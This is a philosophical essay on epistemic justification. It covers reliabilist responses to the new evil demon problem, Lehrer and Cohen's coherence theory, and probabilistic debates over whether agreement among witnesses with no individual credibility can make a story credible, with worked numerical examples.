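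Most reliabilists have tried to allow that Vicki is justified, which has led them to ask in which possible worlds a process has to be reliable. In 1986 Goldman proposed "normal worlds", those that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Perception is reliable in those worlds, so Vicki's beliefs count as justified. Goldman gave up this proposal two years later, partly because of an example he credited to Cohen. In it, aliens detect their surroundings by clairvoyance waves as accurately as we do by light. Clairvoyance is not reliable in normal worlds, so the proposal implies that the aliens' beliefs are unjustified, which seems wrong.

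Goldman then distinguished strong justification, which requires a reliable process, from weak justification, which a belief has when the process is unreliable but the believer is blameless. On this view Norma's beliefs are strongly justified and Vicki's weakly justified. BonJour objected that this puts them in different classes, whereas the original intuition was that Vicki is at least as justified as Norma. Goldman could meet the objection by changing his definition so that weak justification requires only blamelessness. Norma is blameless too, so both would then have weak justification. But, as Robert Audi noted, a brainwashed person is also blameless, and Vicki's beliefs seem to have more in their favour than a brainwashed person's.

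Ernest Sosa and Juan Comesaña judged Vicki's beliefs by how reliable her way of forming them is in the world of the person judging. We can truly call her beliefs justified, since perception is reliable in our world. But Graham points out that on Sosa's view, Vicki would be saying something false if she called her own beliefs justified, and that is hard to accept. Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Indexical Reliabilism and the New Evil Demon*, raise related difficulties for Comesaña's version from the philosophy of language.

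Tyler Burge answers that perception must be reliable in normal circumstances, which are roughly those in which perceptual states came to represent what they do. This gives the expected results for both Vicki and the aliens. Graham objects that it doesn't explain why reliability in one place should justify a belief in another. The fact that his Scottish banknotes would buy coffee in Glasgow doesn't make them worth anything in a New Jersey café. He suggests that perception has the function of producing true beliefs reliably, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, and that there are several grades of justification. The lowest requires only that perception functions normally, so Vicki has it. The next also requires normal circumstances, so Vicki lacks it and Norma has it.

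Baysan (2017), in *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, argues that reliabilists can call the beliefs of the victim, Vicki, justified without changing their theory. The more usual ways of agreeing that Vicki is justified drop the requirement that the process be reliable where the person uses it, which is the requirement Lehrer and Cohen attacked. Their argument therefore seems to succeed against simple reliabilism, unless one is willing to say that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified.

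### Going up a level

Lehrer and Cohen noticed that a person can reasonably accept that a belief is probably true even when it isn't probable, just as she can reasonably accept something false. They still linked justification to reliability, but moved the connection with truth up a level, from the belief to what the person accepts about the belief. They called this move doxastic ascent.

Lehrer and Cohen's account uses Lehrer's idea of an acceptance system, which is what a person accepts in order to reach truth and avoid error. A belief is justified only if it is probable, on her acceptance system, that the belief is true and that she is reliable in such matters. More exactly, the belief must be more probable on that system than anything it competes with. One proposition competes with another if it is negatively relevant to it, meaning that the second is less probable if the first is true.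 A belief always competes with its own denial, and it also competes with the hypothesis that the believer is unreliable.

Suppose a woman in a shop sees what looks like a red apple. Given her acceptance system, the probability that she is unreliable about colours in this light is 0.02. The apple is red with probability 0.97 if she is reliable and 0.3 if she is not, so the probability that it is red is 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.3, or about 0.96. Her belief beats both competitors, that the apple is not red and that she is unreliable, because their probabilities are far lower, at about 0.04 and 0.02.

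Now a friend warns her that the shop uses red lamps to make the fruit look riper, and the probability that she is unreliable rises to 0.6. The probability that the apple is red falls to 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.57. She should still think the apple is more likely red than not. But she is now more likely to be unreliable than the apple is to be red, so she is no longer justified in believing that it is red.

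A belief can also be extremely probable and still fail to beat a competitor. *Chapter 6, Internal Coherence and Personal Justification* (Mattey, 2002) explains how Lehrer applied the idea to a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If ticket 2 loses, ticket 1 becomes very slightly more likely to win, because only 999 tickets could still win. The belief that ticket 1 will lose therefore competes with the belief that ticket 2 will lose. Since the two beliefs are equally probable, neither beats the other, and nobody is justified in believing that a particular ticket will lose. Lehrer welcomed this result because, if high probability were enough, a person could be justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose, and then apparently that they will all lose.

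### Personal and verific justification

Vicki accepts that her eyes are good and that demons and mad scientists with vats are very rare. Given her acceptance system, it is probable that she sees a tree and that she is reliable about trees, so her belief meets the condition. Lehrer called this personal justification, which depends only on the acceptance system a person actually has.

Lehrer and Cohen were also somewhat inclined to say that people in Vicki's position are not as well justified as they think. To capture this, they used Lehrer's notion of verific justification. A belief has verific justification if it still beats its competitors after every error is deleted from the person's acceptance system. Vicki's system loses her acceptance that she is reliable and that nobody is deceiving her, and without these it is no longer probable that she sees a tree. If Norma has made no relevant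 mistake, her belief survives the deletion. The woman in the shop would lack verific justification if the lamps were on and nobody had warned her.

Personal and verific justification resemble Goldman's weak and strong justification, but the distinction avoids BonJour's complaint because Norma and Vicki have the same personal justification. Norma also has verific justification. In the rest of their paper, Lehrer and Cohen used "justification" to mean personal justification, though they allowed that it might not capture everything we mean by calling a belief justified.

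Verific justification is closer to the truth than personal justification because the believer's errors have been deleted, not because of coherence. No one can delete her own errors this way, since she would have to know which of her beliefs were false. Lehrer later described his theory of knowledge as a mixture of factors inside and outside the believer's perspective, but Bender (1988), in *The Ins and Outs of 'Metaknowledge'*, doubted that the theory supported this description.

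### The regress of probabilities

Lehrer and Cohen considered two objections to their account. One is that it leads to an endless regress. If a person needs to be justified in believing that she is reliable about trees in order to be justified in believing that there is a tree, then she also needs to be justified in believing that she is reliable about her own reliability, and so on.

They answered by weakening the requirement. It only has to be probable on her acceptance system that she is reliable, so she doesn't need a justified belief that she is. But this raises an old problem about probabilities of probabilities, which David Hume argued would eventually destroy any belief. If a belief has a probability of 0.9, and there is a probability of 0.9 that this estimate is right, then only 0.81 seems to be left. A further doubt of the same size leaves 0.73, and enough of them leave almost nothing.

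Lehrer and Cohen replied that we should average the probabilities, because multiplying them treats the belief as certainly false whenever the estimate is wrong. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.9 probability that a tree is in front of her if her eyes are normal, and 0.5 if they are not. She puts the probability that they are normal at 0.95. The average is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88. Then she begins to doubt the figure of 0.95 and thinks there is one chance in ten that it should be 0.6. That figure would make the average 0.74, so her new probability is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.74, or about 0.87. However many further doubts of this kind she has, the result stays between 0.5 and 0.9. Second thoughts can also raise a probability, for instance if she decides her eyes are better than she had supposed.

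This seems a good answer to Hume, but weakening the requirement created a problem, because the acceptance system now justifies beliefs although nothing in it needs to be justified. Wayne Davis and John Bender raised this objection in 1989 and concluded that coherence in Lehrer's sense is not sufficient for justification. Suppose a man accepts that horoscopes are right 95% of the time and that he is good at reading them. He reads that he will meet a stranger on Tuesday, and he believes it. The belief is probable on his acceptance system and may well beat all its competitors, but most people would call it unjustified. Lehrer could answer that the man probably doesn't accept these things purely for the sake of truth. But a sincere astrologer might, and it is hard to see what in Lehrer's account would make his belief unjustified.

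Davis and Bender also thought that the account leaves out how a person's beliefs are based on one another, and that technical defects in Lehrer's definitions make them too weak in some ways and too strong in others. They proposed repairs for some of these defects but thought others could not be repaired.

### Do people think about their own reliability?

The other objection, from Sosa, was that the account is too intellectual. People know there are objects in front of them without having any opinion about their own reliability. Davis and Bender later made a related point about the simplest beliefs. Someone who feels a tingling in her leg seems justified in believing that she does, whether or not anything else she accepts makes that belief more probable than its competitors.

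Lehrer and Cohen answered Sosa with a sketch of how the mind works, based on the psychology of Jerry Fodor and the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. When someone looks at a sheet of white paper, what Fodor called the input system automatically produces a belief that there is a sheet of paper. A central system can then check this belief against her background information. Lehrer therefore distinguished belief, which is often automatic, from acceptance, which is up to her and depends on what else she accepts.

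A believer doesn't need to deliberate each time. Deliberation takes effort, so people follow simple habits until something goes wrong, and the habits may still rest on information that they could cite if asked. She also doesn't need an intuitive grasp of every level of reflection. If she sees a friend, she believes that she sees him, and believes that she believes it. By the fourth "I believe that," her intuition fails, but she can still work out what the sentence means. Lehrer and Cohen thought this sort of understanding was enough.

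Lehrer and Cohen also thought that people are fairly good at judging their own beliefs. We often ask a witness how sure she is, which would be pointless if people couldn't judge this. They cited psychological research on memory in which even quite young children could evaluate their own memories. They admitted that people are much worse at this when they have seen something complex or unusual, and thought this was why courts often treat eyewitness testimony as something less than knowledge.

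Very small children and animals cannot evaluate their beliefs in this way. Lehrer and Cohen preferred to say that both have information but not knowledge, though they were willing to call it a primitive form of knowledge to avoid a quarrel about words. They acknowledged that the disagreement came down to a basic difference in intuition. Their reply seems to defend a demanding kind of knowledge better than it defends a theory of justification. A three-year-old who believes there is a dog in the room because she is looking at it surely has more in her favour than a lucky guesser, even if she has never wondered whether she is good at recognising dogs.

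### Why a red light matters

Lehrer and Cohen thought that foundationalists failed to explain the connection with truth at all. Their main example was John Pollock's theory. According to Pollock, if something looks red to a person, she has a prima facie reason to believe that there is something red in front of her, meaning that she is justified unless something defeats the reason. Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. She may learn that there are no red objects in the room, which is a reason to think that her belief is false. Or she may learn that a red light is on, which is no reason to think that the object isn't red but shows that looking red is no longer a sign of being red.

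The effect of the red light can be described in terms of probability. Suppose that one in five objects in the room is red. In white light, a red object looks red with probability 0.95, and an object of any other colour looks red with probability 0.05. By Bayes's rule, an object's looking red multiplies the odds that it is red by 19, from 1:4 to 19:4, a probability of about 0.83. In red light, an object of any colour looks red with probability 0.95, so its looking red leaves the probability that it is red at 0.2.

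This explanation assumes that an object's looking red justifies the belief because it makes the belief likely to be true. But Pollock's principle did not require this connection. He thought the principle was true because of what words like "red" mean. Roderick Chisholm thought his own similar principle about perception was an a priori truth. Lehrer and Cohen argued that if it is a brute fact that looking red justifies the belief, then it is an "utter mystery" why turning on a red light should take the justification away.

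Chisholm said that a person who wants to believe truths and avoid falsehoods should believe what is justified. Lehrer and Cohen took this as support for their own view. They argued that Chisholm was assuming his principles are a good guide to truth, and that including this assumption in his theory would have made it a coherence theory.

A foundationalist might prefer to add that looking red really does make it probable that a thing is red. But if the connection has to hold in the believer's actual surroundings, Vicki's beliefs about colours are unjustified, and the demon argument applies to foundationalism too. If she only has to accept the connection, the foundationalist has conceded Lehrer and Cohen's point. The foundationalist's best option is probably in between, such as requiring the connection to hold in normal circumstances. Burge later proposed much the same for reliabilists.

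James van Cleve had argued in 1979 that a foundationalist can establish the connection between justification and truth after acquiring justified beliefs. If a principle about perception is true, it gives a person justified beliefs about her surroundings. She can use these to find out how often such beliefs are true, and if they usually are, she can infer that the principle is a good guide to truth. The reasoning is not circular, because it requires the principle to be true but does not use it as a premise.

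Lehrer and Cohen conceded this "rather surprising result". They objected that it doesn't explain why perceptual beliefs are justified in the first place, in the same way that a list of just acts doesn't explain what makes them just. They thought the difference might be one of method, since foundationalists try to presuppose as little as possible, while coherentists try to leave as little as possible unexplained.

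Lehrer and Cohen's objection shows that Pollock and Chisholm left something important out, but it also applies to some extent to Lehrer and Cohen's own theory. They admitted that every theory of justification needs some general principle. Theirs is that a belief is justified if it is probable on the person's acceptance system and beats its competitors there. Their only reason for thinking that being probable in this sense justifies a belief was that the principle agrees with our intuitions about cases like Vicki's.

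### Probable by one's own lights

Lehrer and Cohen established a connection between justification and what a person accepts about truth. Their account implies that her justified beliefs are never improbable given what she accepts, but not that they are probably true. Norma's acceptance system may assign a probability of 0.95 to each of her 100 beliefs, and Vicki's may assign the same probability to each of hers. Yet Norma is right about 95 times, while Vicki is hardly ever right.

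Lehrer and Cohen would not have regarded this as a defect, since they had argued that a deceived person can be justified. If a believer asks whether her beliefs are likely to be true, her acceptance system gives her reasons to answer that they are. But it would do the same for Vicki and for the sincere astrologer, so the fact that coherent believers accept that their beliefs are likely to be true will not reassure someone who doubts whether they are.

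The demon argument leaves room for the stronger claim that coherence makes beliefs probable. A belief can be called probable because beliefs of its kind are usually true in the believer's world, and in that sense Vicki's beliefs are improbable. It can also be called probable because the evidence strongly supports it. A bet that a fair die will not land on six is still a good bet even if the die lands on six. A coherentist can likewise say that coherence makes Vicki's beliefs probable and that she has been extraordinarily unlucky. For this to be more than a report of her own opinion, the probabilities must not depend on what she happens to accept. BonJour tried to supply such probabilities, but Lehrer and Cohen did not.

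### Lehrer's later theory

In his later work Lehrer replaced the comparison of probabilities with answering objections. He also replaced the acceptance system with an evaluation system, which adds the person's reasonings and her preferences for accepting some things over others. An objection is anything whose truth would make a claim less reasonable to accept than its falsity would. Mattey describes Lehrer's illustration, an imaginary game between a claimant and a critic. The claimant says that he sees a zebra at the Edinburgh Zoo, and the critic suggests, following an example of Dretske's, that it is a mule painted with stripes. The claimant doesn't have to prove that it isn't, and only needs an evaluation system on which it is more reasonable to accept that he sees a zebra than that he sees a painted mule.

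Some objections are too plausible to answer in this way. "I sometimes make mistakes about what I see" is a reason for doubt, and for most people almost certainly true. Lehrer said one can neutralize it by adding "but I am not making one now", provided the two statements together are no less reasonable to accept than the objection alone. This could not work if reasonableness were simply probability. If the objection has probability 0.99 and the added statement 0.98, and the two are independent, the probability that both are true is about 0.97.

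Lehrer therefore held that an informative statement can be reasonable to accept even though it carries a slightly greater risk of error. He mentioned simplicity, explanatory power and practical value as other possible considerations, and he did not define reasonableness. These considerations further weaken the connection between justification and truth. A more informative statement, for example, is usually less likely to be true.

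Lehrer also gave a central place to a principle of trustworthiness: "I am trustworthy in what I accept". A person who accepts it can reason that it is reasonable for her to accept a given claim because she accepts it and is trustworthy in what she accepts. She can support the principle by her record of having mostly been right, but her beliefs about that record are also things she accepts. She can also apply the principle to itself, since she accepts it too. Lehrer acknowledged that this reasoning is circular, but thought the circularity was a fault only when someone uses the argument to convince a sceptic. The principle may help to explain why her acceptances are reasonable if she is in fact trustworthy, but it gives her no independent evidence that she is.

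In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsson doubts that Lehrer's theory is a coherence theory in the usual sense, because Lehrer's coherence has little in common with mutual support. It is a relation between one claim and a person's system, and Lehrer denied that it depends on how coherent the system is as a whole. Olsson finds it hard to understand how a belief could fit into a system except by making the whole system more coherent. Lehrer could reply that a person's trustworthiness and her particular acceptances do support one another. But if Olsson is right, arguments about whether mutual support makes beliefs likely to be true do not directly decide whether Lehrer's theory is correct.

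In *Coherence and the Truth Connection* (2005), Lehrer addressed the complaint that, on a theory like his, coherence leads to truth only by luck. He answered that principles of justified acceptance explain the connection. This is plausible for Norma, because her care in deciding what to accept is part of why she is usually right. But Lehrer also allowed that a trustworthy person may be deceived through no fault of her own. Vicki is wrong about the trees even though she can answer or neutralize every objection that Norma can.

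## Whether agreement among witnesses can create credibility

For Lehrer, coherence is a relation between one claim and everything a person accepts. In the more familiar kind of coherence, several reports support one another. Lewis and BonJour disagreed about whether this mutual support can give credibility to reports that had none to begin with. They argued over a single example, which is simple enough that probability theory can settle much of the dispute.

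Lewis imagined several witnesses, none of them especially trustworthy, who independently tell the same detailed story. One witness's report would give the story little support, and the story may be improbable to begin with. But Lewis thought the witnesses' agreement could make it practically certain, because there are so many false stories they could tell that they would almost never tell the same one by chance. He compared this coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large lot.

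Lewis also thought that each report must make its content at least slightly more probable. Otherwise no amount of agreement would help, just as a novel's coherence does not help to show that its events took place. BonJour replied that Lewis's own example proved him wrong. If the witnesses were independent, enough agreement would "dictate the hypothesis of truth telling as the only available explanation". He thought this was true even of habitual liars, whose reports are far more likely to be false than true. The dispute mattered to BonJour because, if Lewis is right, coherence can only increase credibility that beliefs already have, as weak foundationalists hold.

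### Independence given the facts

Let A be the story, E1 the first witness's report of it, and E2 the second's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the dispute as one about three conditions:

- No individual credibility: P(A | E1) = P(A) and P(A | E2) = P(A).
- Conditional independence: P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A) and P(E2 | E1, not-A) = P(E2 | not-A).
- Support from agreement: P(A | E1, E2) > P(A).

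On this reading, BonJour thought witnesses could meet all three conditions, and Lewis thought they could not. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that Lewis was right, and Olsson extended the proof in 2002 to witnesses who report different things.

The proof depends on the reports being conditionally independent, which is different from their having unrelated contents. In Olsson's example, Robert is a robbery suspect. Helen says that he has a gun, and Peter says that he is a professional criminal. The contents of their reports would be unrelated if learning that Robert is a criminal did not make it more likely that he has a gun. If independence required this, two witnesses who agreed could never be independent, which is absurd.

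One might also call the witnesses independent if hearing Peter's report would not change how likely Helen is to make hers. This definition is too strict. Suppose that 10% of suspects are professional criminals, and that 60% of the criminals and 10% of the others have guns. Each witness makes their report with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Before Peter speaks, the probability that Helen will say Robert has a gun is 0.26. After Peter reports that Robert is a criminal, it rises to 0.29, even if the two witnesses have never met. Peter's report makes it more likely that Robert is a criminal, and therefore that he has a gun, which makes Helen more likely to report one.

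Conditional independence allows the two reports to be connected through the facts they describe. Given whether Robert is a criminal and whether he has a gun, Peter's report should not affect how likely Helen's is. If it does, something else connects the reports, such as a conversation between the witnesses. Olsson pointed out that independence can come in degrees. If Peter influences Helen only slightly, their agreement still adds some credibility, but less than if they were independent.

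### Why worthless reports stay worthless

The proof takes three steps.

1. By Bayes's rule, a report leaves the odds on A unchanged only if it is equally likely whether A is true or false. If neither witness has individual credibility, P(E1 | A) = P(E1 | not-A) and P(E2 | A) = P(E2 | not-A).
2. By conditional independence, the probability that both witnesses report A, if A is true, is P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | A). If A is false, it is P(E1 | not-A) × P(E2 | not-A).
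3. By the first step, these two products are equal. The pair of reports is therefore as likely if A is false as if it is true, and P(A | E1, E2) = P(A).

The same reasoning works for any number of witnesses, since each one multiplies the odds by 1. But if each witness has a little credibility, the odds grow quickly. In the table, A starts with a probability of 0.01, and the columns differ in how much more likely each witness is to report A if it is true than if it is false.

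| Number of reports | 3 times as likely | 1.1 times as likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.016 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.026 | 0.01 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.01 |

The middle column supports Lewis's claim about slight credibility. No one would take much notice of a witness who raises the probability of a story from 0.01 to 0.011, but 49 such witnesses together make it more likely than not.

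Olsson's version covers reports that cohere without being identical. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that Helen says Robert has a gun, whether or not he has one, and a 0.2 probability that Peter says Robert is a criminal, whether or not he is. In each of the four possible cases (gun or no gun, criminal or not), the probability of hearing both reports is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The reports therefore do not favour any of the four cases, and the probability that Robert is an armed criminal does not change, even though the reports fit together well.

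Conditional independence also matters when the witnesses have some credibility. Suppose that A is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, both witnesses report it with probability 0.1, only the first with probability 0.4, and only the second with probability 0.4. If it is false, the figures are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, perhaps because someone who invents a story tends to bribe two people to tell it. Either report alone raises the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.63, but both together lower it to about 0.33. When the reports are conditionally independent, two credible reports always support A more strongly than either one does. Van Cleve (2011), in *Can coherence generate warrant ex nihilo?*, also concluded that coherence can increase credibility but cannot create it from nothing.

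### Why agreement seems to be enough

This result can be hard to believe. Roche describes a crime with ten suspects, including Smith, so the initial probability that Smith did it is 0.1. Twenty witnesses who have not spoken to each other all name him. It seems incredible that the probability should still be 0.1, even if none of the witnesses has any credibility.

If the witnesses pick names at random, the probability that they all pick Smith is one in 10^20. But that probability is the same whether or not Smith is guilty, so their agreement is no evidence against him. A surprising event supports a hypothesis only if the event would be less surprising if the hypothesis were true.

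BonJour would say that the agreement suggests the witnesses weren't picking at random. But a witness with no individual credibility is less likely to be honest than we tend to imagine, a point Roche takes from Tomoji Shogenji and Olsson. Suppose every witness is either a truth-teller or a liar who names one of the nine wrong suspects at random. If Smith is guilty, only truth-tellers name him. If he is innocent, one liar in nine does. A witness has no individual credibility if a report naming Smith is equally likely either way, which requires liars to be nine times as common as truth-tellers.

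We probably imagine that witnesses we know nothing about are as likely to be truthful as not. In that case, a single report multiplies the odds that Smith did it by 9, which raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5. A second report raises it to 0.9 and a third to about 0.99. Agreement is very persuasive here, but each witness already had individual credibility before the others spoke.

### Two meanings of "no credibility"

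Roche thinks BonJour did not mean "no credibility" in the sense used in the proof. BonJour described witnesses with "negative credibility" as those whose reports were more likely to be false than true. Roche therefore takes "no credibility" to mean that the probability of A given the report is exactly 0.5. By this standard, the witnesses who are as likely to be truthful as not have no credibility, but their agreement still makes Smith's guilt probable.

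Van Cleve had examined the dispute in this sense in 2005, when he took Lewis to require that a remembered event be more probable than not, given that someone remembers it. He used a formula from Huemer's 1997 paper. Suppose that a question has n equally likely answers and that each of two independent witnesses answers correctly with probability p. The probability that both are right is p². The probability that both are wrong and give the same answer is (1 − p)² / (n − 1), because the second witness must choose the same wrong answer as the first. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore:

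p² / (p² + (1 − p)² / (n − 1))

If there are only two possible answers, agreement helps only when each witness is right more than half the time. Two witnesses who are each right 60% of the time are right 69% of the time when they agree, and two who are each right 10% of the time are right only 1% of the time when they agree. But with ten possible answers, such as the last digit of a licence plate, two witnesses who are each right 30% of the time are right 62% of the time when they agree. With 100 possible answers, this rises to 95%.

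BonJour was therefore right that witnesses who are usually wrong, such as habitual liars, can make a story probable by agreeing, but only if each is right more often than someone who guesses. With ten possible answers, two witnesses who are each right 10% of the time are also right 10% of the time when they agree. If each is right 5% of the time, agreement lowers the probability that their answer is true to about 2%.

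A probability of 0.5 is an odd standard of credibility, because it ignores how probable the story was beforehand. A report that lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and one that raised it from 0.001 to 0.5 would both count as having no credibility. Olsson thinks it may be more charitable not to attribute this standard to BonJour. His main objection is that if BonJour did accept it, each report would raise the probability of its content before coherence was considered, and BonJour had claimed that, unlike Lewis, he did not require this. This is a real problem for BonJour, since Roche's reading makes his claim about witnesses true by making it compatible with Lewis's.

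Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, argues that the proofs don't apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. An invented case shows how details can matter. Smith is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the thief's hat was one of ten equally likely colours. Each witness is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar, and liars say the opposite of the truth about Smith and make up a colour. If one witness says that it was Smith, in a green hat, the probability of Smith's guilt stays at 0.5. Then a second witness independently says exactly the same. If Smith is guilty, both are truth-tellers and were bound to name the same colour. If he is innocent, both are liars and had only a one in ten chance of inventing the same colour. The probability of his guilt therefore rises to about 0.91.

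This seems close to what BonJour had in mind, since neither report alone was evidence against Smith. But each report was some evidence for its whole content, that Smith did it in a green hat, because it raised the probability of that from 0.05 to 0.5. The details let the witnesses show that they are truthful only because a truthful witness is likely to get the details right.

### Lewis's weaker kind of independence

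Lewis's notion of independence was weaker than conditional independence. He required only that one report not make the other more likely if the story is false, and set no such condition if it is true. Olsson thought this was too weak. In 2005 he pointed out that, under Lewis's notion, reports that individually provide no evidence for a story can provide some together, which Lewis had denied.

Suppose two lamps are as likely as not to share a switch, and each is on half the time. If they are on separate switches, they are on or off independently of each other, as Lewis required. Seeing that one lamp is on is no evidence about the wiring. But seeing that both are on raises the probability that they share a switch from 1/2 to 2/3, because both are on half the time if they share a switch and a quarter of the time if they don't.

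Probability theory therefore allows two facts to be evidence together even if neither is evidence alone. But seeing both lamps off is just as good evidence that they share a switch as seeing both on. This is harmless for lamps, but it would be strange if two witnesses who both denied a claim thereby supported it.

### Huemer's change of mind

Huemer later came to think that his 1997 proof did not refute coherentism. He first argued this in *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007) and developed the argument in a 2011 paper, which he summarises in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* He still finds coherentism implausible, but no longer thinks that probability theory alone refutes it.

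He had adopted conditional independence to exclude cases where the second witness finds out what the first will say and then repeats it. He now thought that a weaker condition would do. It is enough that, once the first witness has reported A, the second is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false:

P(E2 | E1, A) > P(E2 | E1, not-A)

If the reports have no individual credibility, agreement supports A exactly when this condition holds. The father in the earlier example can consider the reports one at a time. The first leaves his odds on A unchanged. The second multiplies them by P(E2 | E1, A) / P(E2 | E1, not-A), so agreement supports A if and only if this fraction is greater than 1. For such reports, assuming the condition amounts to assuming that agreement supports A, so the condition does little to explain why it should.

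It also leads to the same problem as the lamps. Suppose A has a prior probability of 0.5 and the witnesses behave as follows.

| Who reports A | Probability if A is true | Probability if A is false | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Only the first | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Only the second | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Each witness reports A half the time, whether or not A is true, so neither has any individual credibility. The probability of A rises to 0.8 if both witnesses report it, but also if neither does. So if the witnesses are answering yes or no to whether Smith did it, two denials are good evidence that he did.

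Changing the numbers doesn't avoid this result. Suppose that each report is worthless by itself, and that both witnesses report A with probability x if it is true and y if it is false, where x is greater than y. The probability that neither reports A is then 1 − P(E1) − P(E2) + x if A is true, and 1 − P(E1) − P(E2) + y if it is false. The first is larger by x − y, so joint silence is always evidence for A, and a report from only one witness is always evidence against it. The derivation uses only the ordinary rules of probability and assumes nothing about independence. Even with a weaker notion of independence, then, if worthless reports can together support A, joint silence must support it too.

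### The second condition and its price

Huemer avoided the problem by changing what it means for a report to have no credibility. On his new definition, a report by one witness that the other doesn't match leaves the probability of A where it was:

P(A | E1, not-E2) = P(A | E2, not-E1) = P(A)

He thought this more accurately expressed the idea that a single witness justifies nothing. The following probabilities satisfy the new definition, and A again has a prior probability of 0.5.

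| Who reports A | Probability if A is true | Probability if A is false | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Only the first | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Only the second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

Agreement still raises the probability of A to 0.8, a lone report leaves it unchanged, and joint silence now lowers it, as it should.

Huemer's two new conditions imply that agreement supports what the witnesses report, although he showed only that the conditions are compatible with such support. Olsson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia that a critic might call Huemer's defence incomplete for this reason. By the new definition, the probability that only the first witness reports A is the same whether A is true or false. Let u be this probability, assumed not to be zero, and let x and y be the probabilities that both witnesses report A if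 it is true and if it is false. Then P(E2 | E1, A) is x / (x + u) and P(E2 | E1, not-A) is y / (y + u). The first fraction is larger only if x is larger than y, meaning that two reports are more likely if A is true.

Huemer's repair runs into difficulty when someone has heard the first witness but doesn't yet know whether the second will agree. In the second table, the first witness reports A with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 if A is true and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 if A is false. Her report doubles the odds of A and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.67, so it has individual credibility.

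This follows from the new definition whatever the numbers are. After the first report, the probability of A is an average over the two things the second witness may do:

P(A | E1) = P(E2 | E1) × P(A | E1, E2) + P(not-E2 | E1) × P(A | E1, not-E2)

The probability of A is higher than at the start if the second witness agrees, and unchanged from the start if she doesn't. As long as there is some chance that she will agree, the weighted average of these two probabilities must be higher than the starting probability. In the example, the second witness agrees with probability 5/9, and 5/9 × 0.8 + 4/9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.67.

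Huemer's conditions imply that P(A | E1) > P(A). Lewis required this condition, and BonJour, on the usual reading, denied it. Huemer avoids the charge that coherentism is inconsistent by defining lack of credibility so that the report of a witness who lacks it can still raise the probability of A.

A coherentist might answer that a lone report gets all its credibility from the prospect of agreement, since the rise in the average above comes entirely from the case in which the second witness agrees. But the same is true of ordinary witnesses. Suppose that two people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 80% of the time. If one says yes and the other no, the probability stays where it was. If both say yes, it rises. These witnesses meet all of Huemer's conditions, but each is credible because she is usually right, whether or not the other exists. Huemer's conditions therefore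 cannot distinguish between credibility that comes from coherence and credibility that a witness has on her own.

Olsson objected that Huemer had saved coherentism by separating it from the way philosophers and computer scientists normally apply probability, where conditional independence is a standard and fruitful idea. But its success elsewhere doesn't prove that it is right for witnesses, and Huemer was entitled to look for a better idea. The objection from the single report is more serious, because it uses only Huemer's own conditions. A more radical response is to give up the probabilistic treatment in favour of a model based on explanation, as Poston (2021) does in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*.

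### Whether coherentists need worthless reports

Roche thinks a coherentist can accept that reports have individual credibility. A coherentist denies that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, but individual credibility depends on how probable something is given that a person believes it, not on her reasons for believing it. Roche adapts a case of BonJour's in which Norman, who is clairvoyant without knowing it, believes that the President is in New York. Because his clairvoyance is reliable, the President is much more likely to be there given that Norman believes it. The belief therefore has individual credibility, but a coherentist will say that it isn't justified, because none of Norman's other beliefs support it.

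McGrew (2015), in *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism*, draws a similar distinction between how well justified a belief is and how strongly it supports something else. She thinks coherentists and foundationalists disagree only about how beliefs are justified. A coherentist can accept that believing all the balls in a bag have even numbers supports, by itself, the belief that the next ball won't be a three. A foundationalist can hold that her basic beliefs are certain and still think that some of them support conclusions about the world only in combination. If McGrew is right, the proof doesn't count against coherentism or in favour of foundationalism.

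Huemer argued in 2007 that a coherentist must deny individual credibility. Coherentists often object that foundations are arbitrary because nothing supports them, and Huemer thought the same objection would apply to beliefs with only a little credibility. McGrew replies that Huemer moved from a little justification to a little credibility without noticing the difference.

The distinction is sound, so the proof doesn't refute the coherentist's view of what justifies beliefs. Roche adds that a theory of justification need not work in the worst conditions. His example is evidentialism, Richard Feldman and Earl Conee's view that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. Evidentialists allow that a person whose ways of forming beliefs are highly unreliable may still have justified beliefs, and Roche thinks it would be far too demanding to require that her justification make those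 beliefs probable. He prefers the test he finds in BonJour, which starts with a person who doesn't know how reliable she is. Such a person has some individual credibility if reliable and unreliable processes are equally likely.

But BonJour cannot use the distinction so easily. He required believers to have access to a reason for thinking their beliefs are likely to be true, and Norman has none. If coherence indicates truth only when a person's separate beliefs are already credible, a believer who follows BonJour's rule needs a reason to think hers are. She cannot get that reason from coherence alone, because coherence is evidence of truth only if her beliefs are credible. Assuming at the start that she is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable would give her what she needs, but she would then have to justify that assumption.

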